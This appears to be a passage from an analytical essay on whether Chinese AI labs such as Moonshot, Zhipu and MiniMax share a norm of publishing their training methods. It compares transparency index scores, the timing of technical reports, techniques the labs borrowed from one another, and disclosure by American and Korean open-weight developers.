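At least one US developer has disclosed its methods. Microsoft AI (2026) published a technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters and a trillion in total, almost the same proportions as K2. The report covers pre-training decisions and an RL recipe, and Microsoft says it hopes to encourage a more transparent approach. It describes the training data as "clean, enterprise-grade data", which, like Moonshot's "curated, high-quality data", doesn't identify a source.

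### How an open model can score low on transparency

For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their practices. Seven of the 13 companies they scored supplied a report. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers gathered public information with some help from an AI agent.

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though stricter indicators probably explain part of the fall. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest with 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Both release their model weights, but they scored below the average of about 40 that the published group averages imply for four closed US companies, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

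Stanford CRFM attributes the US companies' lead mainly to the downstream indicators, which cover topics such as usage, impact and accountability. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so DeepSeek and Alibaba may have scored low partly because they didn't engage with the index. This can't fully explain the gap, though, because the researchers also had to compile Anthropic's information themselves.

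The index didn't score K2, but the model shows how a detailed report can earn so few points. The open weights would be worth one point. The architecture, the token count and the description of the training stages might add five or so, and MuonClip would add nothing. Other indicators ask for information that Moonshot doesn't give in its report:

- the five largest sources of each type of data
- the name of the web crawler and how sites can opt out
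- the pay and location of the people who produce training data
- the energy, water and carbon involved in the final training run
- the number of users and how the company enforces its rules

Some of this is harder for an open developer to provide, since a company can't track everyone who runs weights it has given away. But Moonshot also runs a chatbot and sells access to its models, and it could report on those. Open-weight developers can still score well. The five in the index scored higher on average than the eight closed developers, largely because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

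### Reasons for withholding methods

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The competition argument is easy to believe. MiniMax published CISPO in June 2025, and within months a group with several members at Meta had built it into its own training recipe. The safety argument also has some force for methods that would help anyone build a more capable model, but much less for the names of data sources or the energy used in a training run, which closed labs also tend to withhold.

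Wan and colleagues regard transparency as a public good that helps outsiders hold companies to account, reduces harm and promotes competition. They conclude that the large differences between companies' scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. IBM's example supports their case, since it disclosed almost everything the index covers and stayed in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may want such information before they buy, and it isn't racing OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable model. Its score is good evidence that a company can disclose its data sources and energy use, but weaker evidence that a leading lab could publish its training methods with as little harm to its business.

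## Is this openness a norm among Chinese labs?

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are competing to build the most capable models they can, yet they published many of their training methods. Chinese labs may expect this of one another. Or publishing may have worked well for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and the others copied them. The habit may also have little to do with China, if companies anywhere that trail the leaders and give away their weights tend to publish their methods too.

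If publishing technical reports is a norm among Chinese labs, even closed Chinese models should come with them. If the other labs copied DeepSeek and Qwen, their reports should have started appearing after those two labs' reports. If openness is typical of open-weight challengers in any country, American and Korean ones should disclose about as much as Chinese ones.

### Who published first

| Date | Event |
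|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu publish a report on GLM-130B |
| July 2023 | Liang Wenfeng founds DeepSeek |
| September 2023 | Alibaba publishes its first Qwen report |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes its report on DeepSeek-V3 |
| 14 January 2025 | MiniMax publishes *MiniMax-01* |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot announces Kimi k1.5 on the same day |

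Zhipu's GLM-130B report came out nine months before DeepSeek existed, so Zhipu can't have learned this openness from DeepSeek. The GLM-130B team trained the model for 60 days on 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, and released the weights, the code and even the training logs. Three years later, Zhipu named no chip for GLM-4.5, possibly because the US government had put the company on its export blacklist in January 2025.

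Zhipu hasn't always been open, though. In 2024 it sold access to its flagship, GLM-4, but released the weights of only a much smaller version. Zhipu returned to openness with GLM-4.5, and DeepSeek's success may well have encouraged it to do so.

*MiniMax-01* (2025), the report on the model that M1 was developed from, appeared six days before R1. It is detailed; MiniMax explains, for example, that it chose the model's size so that one machine with eight GPUs could process more than a million tokens. Neither this report nor k1.5's can have imitated R1, but both compare their models with DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had been publishing detailed reports since early 2024. MiniMax and Moonshot had published nothing comparable about their earlier flagship models. DeepSeek's example could have influenced them before R1 made it famous.

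Moonshot disclosed part of the recipe for k1.5 but kept the model closed, which resembled an academic custom more than DeepSeek's strategy of releasing weights along with its reports. *Kimi k1.5* states that Moonshot was "not open-sourcing our proprietary model at this time", then describes its data methods at length and leaves experiments on scaling the architecture to future publications. Six months later, after R1's weights had made DeepSeek famous, Moonshot released K2's weights. DeepSeek more plausibly influenced Moonshot's decision to release weights than its decision to write reports.

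### What the labs took from one another

DeepSeek clearly influenced the models themselves. Moonshot describes K2's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's, and *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an engineer's commentary, lists the changes. K2 has 384 experts per layer where V3 has 256, and 64 attention heads where V3 has 128. Moonshot had found that doubling the heads would cut the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would increase the computation needed to run the model on very long inputs by 83%. The learning rates are also close. DeepSeek held V3's rate at 0.00022 for 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it to a tenth of that, and Moonshot did almost the same with K2, starting from 0.0002.

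*MiniMax-M1* draws on work from several Chinese labs. Its reinforcement learning algorithm, CISPO, scores each answer relative to its group, as DeepSeek's GRPO does. MiniMax took two other techniques, including a length penalty, from DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers had published three months earlier, and it tested the result on an Alibaba model. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 with the Muon optimizer after Moonshot showed in February 2025 that Muon worked on larger models. Keller Jordan and colleagues in the US developed Muon, so the Chinese labs also borrow from outside China.

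Moonshot's K3, from July 2026, builds on methods published by its rival DeepSeek. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical commentary, traces K3's compressed attention to DeepSeek-V2 and its shared experts to an earlier DeepSeek paper. It also explains how Moonshot replaced DeepSeek-V3's method of spreading tokens evenly among experts. In V3, the router adds a bias to each expert's score. After each step, the training software raises or lowers that bias by a fixed amount, whether the expert has 1% too many tokens or ten times too many. With K3's 896 experts per layer, this fixed correction either overshoots or takes too long. Moonshot's software instead uses the scores in the latest batch to calculate the bias that would have given each expert its fair share of tokens.

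Other ideas seem to have spread between the labs too, although it is harder to prove who took what from whom, and labs working on the same problem can arrive at the same answer independently. K3's learning rate falls along a cosine curve, like GLM-4.5's but unlike K2's. Zhipu's February 2026 report on GLM-5 describes applying Muon to each attention head separately, and Moonshot did much the same with K3 five months later. Moonshot also trained nine expert models for K3 and distilled them into one, which resembles Zhipu's approach to GLM-4.5.

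### DeepSeek and Qwen as yardsticks

DeepSeek discloses more about compute than any of the three companies. Its V3 report gives 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for the full training run, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training and 5,000 to post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and experiments.

V3's figures also help with estimates for other models. DeepSeek trained 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. If Moonshot's software was as efficient as DeepSeek's, K2's pre-training took about 2.4 million GPU-hours, compared with the earlier estimate of 2 million.

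Alibaba's Qwen3 report (May 2025) discloses less. It gives the models' sizes and the number of training tokens, 36 trillion, and describes post-training stage by stage. It also reports that RL on just 3,995 problems raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1. Alibaba says it used scaling laws to help choose the learning rate and batch size, but it doesn't give their values or the GPU-hours for pre-training. Moonshot and Zhipu both published more about their optimizers.

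### Chinese models that stayed closed

Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 is a counterexample to a Chinese norm of openness. In *MiniMax-M1*, MiniMax names it as the only competitive reasoning model with an unconventional attention design, and complains that "few details are disclosed". The complaint is a little harsh, because Tencent had by then published a report on Hunyuan-TurboS, the model T1 was built on. Still, Tencent announced T1 itself without explaining how it was made.

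ByteDance's approach with Seed1.5-Thinking (April 2025) was closer to Moonshot's with k1.5. The report gives the model's size, 200 billion parameters with 20 billion active, and describes the RL data and algorithms, but ByteDance did not release the weights. It had already released the code and training problems for DAPO.

Alibaba provides the clearest evidence. It publishes reports on its open Qwen models, but it withheld the weights of two larger ones, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, and launched them with short announcements. A national norm of sharing research should have covered these too, since the same company built them in the same year as Qwen3. Alibaba seems to follow a weaker custom of treating a technical report as part of an open release.

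Baidu's behaviour looks more like imitation. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. But in June 2025, five months after R1's release, Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models with a technical report.

### Open-weight developers outside China

| Model | Developer | Training methods | Pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | Detailed | Described |
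| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | Mostly withheld | Mostly withheld |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, US | Detailed | Described |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, US | Detailed | Mostly released |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2, US | Detailed | Released |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, South Korea | Detailed | Described |

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but disclosed little about how it trained them. The model card gives the architecture and the training compute, which was 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model. It says little more about training than that OpenAI used trillions of tokens and RL techniques similar to those it used for its closed o3 model. The safety tests go well beyond Moonshot's or Zhipu's. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker with the weights might, and measured how capable it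 became.

The other American developers in the table disclose at least as much as the Chinese labs. Arcee, a start-up, trained three models with Muon and described them in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which cites Moonshot's K2. Nvidia has released the weights, training software and recipes for Nemotron 3, along with the data it has the right to redistribute. Ai2, a non-profit institute, discloses the most. For Olmo 3, it released the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model, so a novelist could search the data for her own books.

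Korean developers publish in much the same style as Moonshot and Zhipu. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage describes filtering 20 trillion tokens down to 10 trillion and combining twelve specialist models into one. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a 688-billion-parameter model and gives its token count, about 8.5 trillion. Both models belong to South Korea's "sovereign AI" effort, so national policy is probably part of the motive for this openness.

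Some companies that are trying to catch up publish their methods without releasing their best weights. Mistral, in France, described in June 2025 how it trained its Magistral reasoning models with RL, but released the weights of only the smaller one. Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 shows that even a very large American company will publish a recipe when it is behind. These cases resemble k1.5. Together with gpt-oss, they suggest that a lab's competitive position explains its disclosure of methods better than its country or its decision to release weights does. Tencent's T1 and Alibaba's closed flagships don't fit this pattern, so being behind is not enough to make a company publish.

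Ai2 and Nvidia have their own reasons to be open, since Ai2 exists to do open research and Nvidia sells the chips that other developers need. But a fully open model can apparently also be strong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), unrelated to Moonshot's K2, presents six "fully open" models and criticises other open-weight developers for rarely releasing their data or explaining their decisions. The largest has 375 billion parameters. In its developers' own tests, it came first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines.

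### What the successors' reports disclose

Moonshot and Zhipu have kept publishing soon after each major release. MiniMax has become slower.

| Model | Release | Technical report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | June 2025 | None |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | July 2025 | Under three weeks |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | August 2025 | Under two weeks |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | May 2026 | About seven months |
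| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | February 2026 | About a week |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | February 2026 | About a week |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 11 days |

MiniMax had already replaced M2 with M2.5 and then M2.7 by the time it published *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which covers all three models. The report describes Forge, MiniMax's system for RL with agents, and how the company built training tasks that software can check. It also says that M2.7 debugs its own training runs, which would interest safety researchers as well as competitors. MiniMax had shared some of its reasoning earlier, including in a blog post on why M2 went back to conventional attention. But for months, developers could download the weights without a full account of how MiniMax had trained the models.

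Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) covers the joint training on text and images and a method for running many agents in parallel. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at the launch that Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base model on another 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that nearly doubles K2's training computation, to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Zhipu's GLM-5 report is similarly informative, giving 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

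K3 has the fullest release of the group. In its *Kimi K3* launch post (2026), Moonshot AI named the main techniques but left out the number of active parameters and promised the rest later. Eleven days afterwards, it published the weights and *Kimi K3* (2026), a 47-page report that puts that number at 104 billion. Moonshot also released much more code than it had with K2. In the research notes *Kimi K3*, Diogenes counted six repositories, including the attention software, the system that ran K3's agents during RL, and two demonstrations that K3 wrote.

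Tim Rots, an independent programmer, tested how complete the description is by writing a version of the architecture from the report (*Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*, 2026). Its parameter counts match Moonshot's to within about 0.1%, though Rots had to guess nine settings that Moonshot's table of specifications leaves out. The exercise confirms that Moonshot described the structure of K3 well. It can't show that the training recipe would produce an equally good model, because the largest version Rots reports training has about 20 million parameters.

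Data remains the weak point. Moonshot described how it collected data for K3 but, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, didn't release the datasets. This matters for more than copyright, because without the data outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot trained K3 on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that it may have, noting that K3 did far worse in an independent British test of cyber skills than its scores on popular benchmarks would predict, and that it was also weak in mathematics. The evidence is thin, since a lab that concentrated on other skills would get the same pattern.

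### Why companies publish, and why they might stop

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection. He said that DeepSeek loses little by publishing, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in early 2025 that he would have released models openly from the start if he could choose again. After K2 came out, the Moonshot engineer Justin Wong wrote on his blog that it would have attracted far less attention as a closed service. He added that open weights force a lab to do better work, because anyone can run the model and check the claimed results.

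A shortage of chips may also affect what these labs have available to publish. Fortune (2026) quoted Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. A lab in that position produces methods that other people want to read about. The shortage explains the content of the reports better than the decision to publish them, since a lab also has reason to keep an efficient method secret.

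Labs that read each other's reports could save on experiments, and Epoch AI, a research group, looked for signs of this. Before listing on the stock market in January 2026, MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development, which their technical reports omit. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated cost of their final training runs. If labs that follow others need fewer experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending than at a leading lab. The share was higher at MiniMax but not at Zhipu, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. At both companies the final runs accounted for less than half of the spending, so even an accurate training cost in a technical report leaves out most of that spending.

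The stock-market listings could also weaken the case for openness, because shareholders expect revenue and anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open model. Moonshot now has more revenue to protect. According to Fortune, it charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Moonshot released K2 under a lightly modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but SemiAnalysis notes that K3's weights have a custom licence, which Diogenes describes as more restrictive than the licences on the code. Open weights also help rivals. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling.

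A company can quickly change how much it discloses, as Meta did. Its Llama 3 report, from July 2024, ran to more than 90 pages and gave the model's size, training tokens, compute and number of chips. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of its first Llama 4 models with a blog post and a model card, but no comparable technical report.
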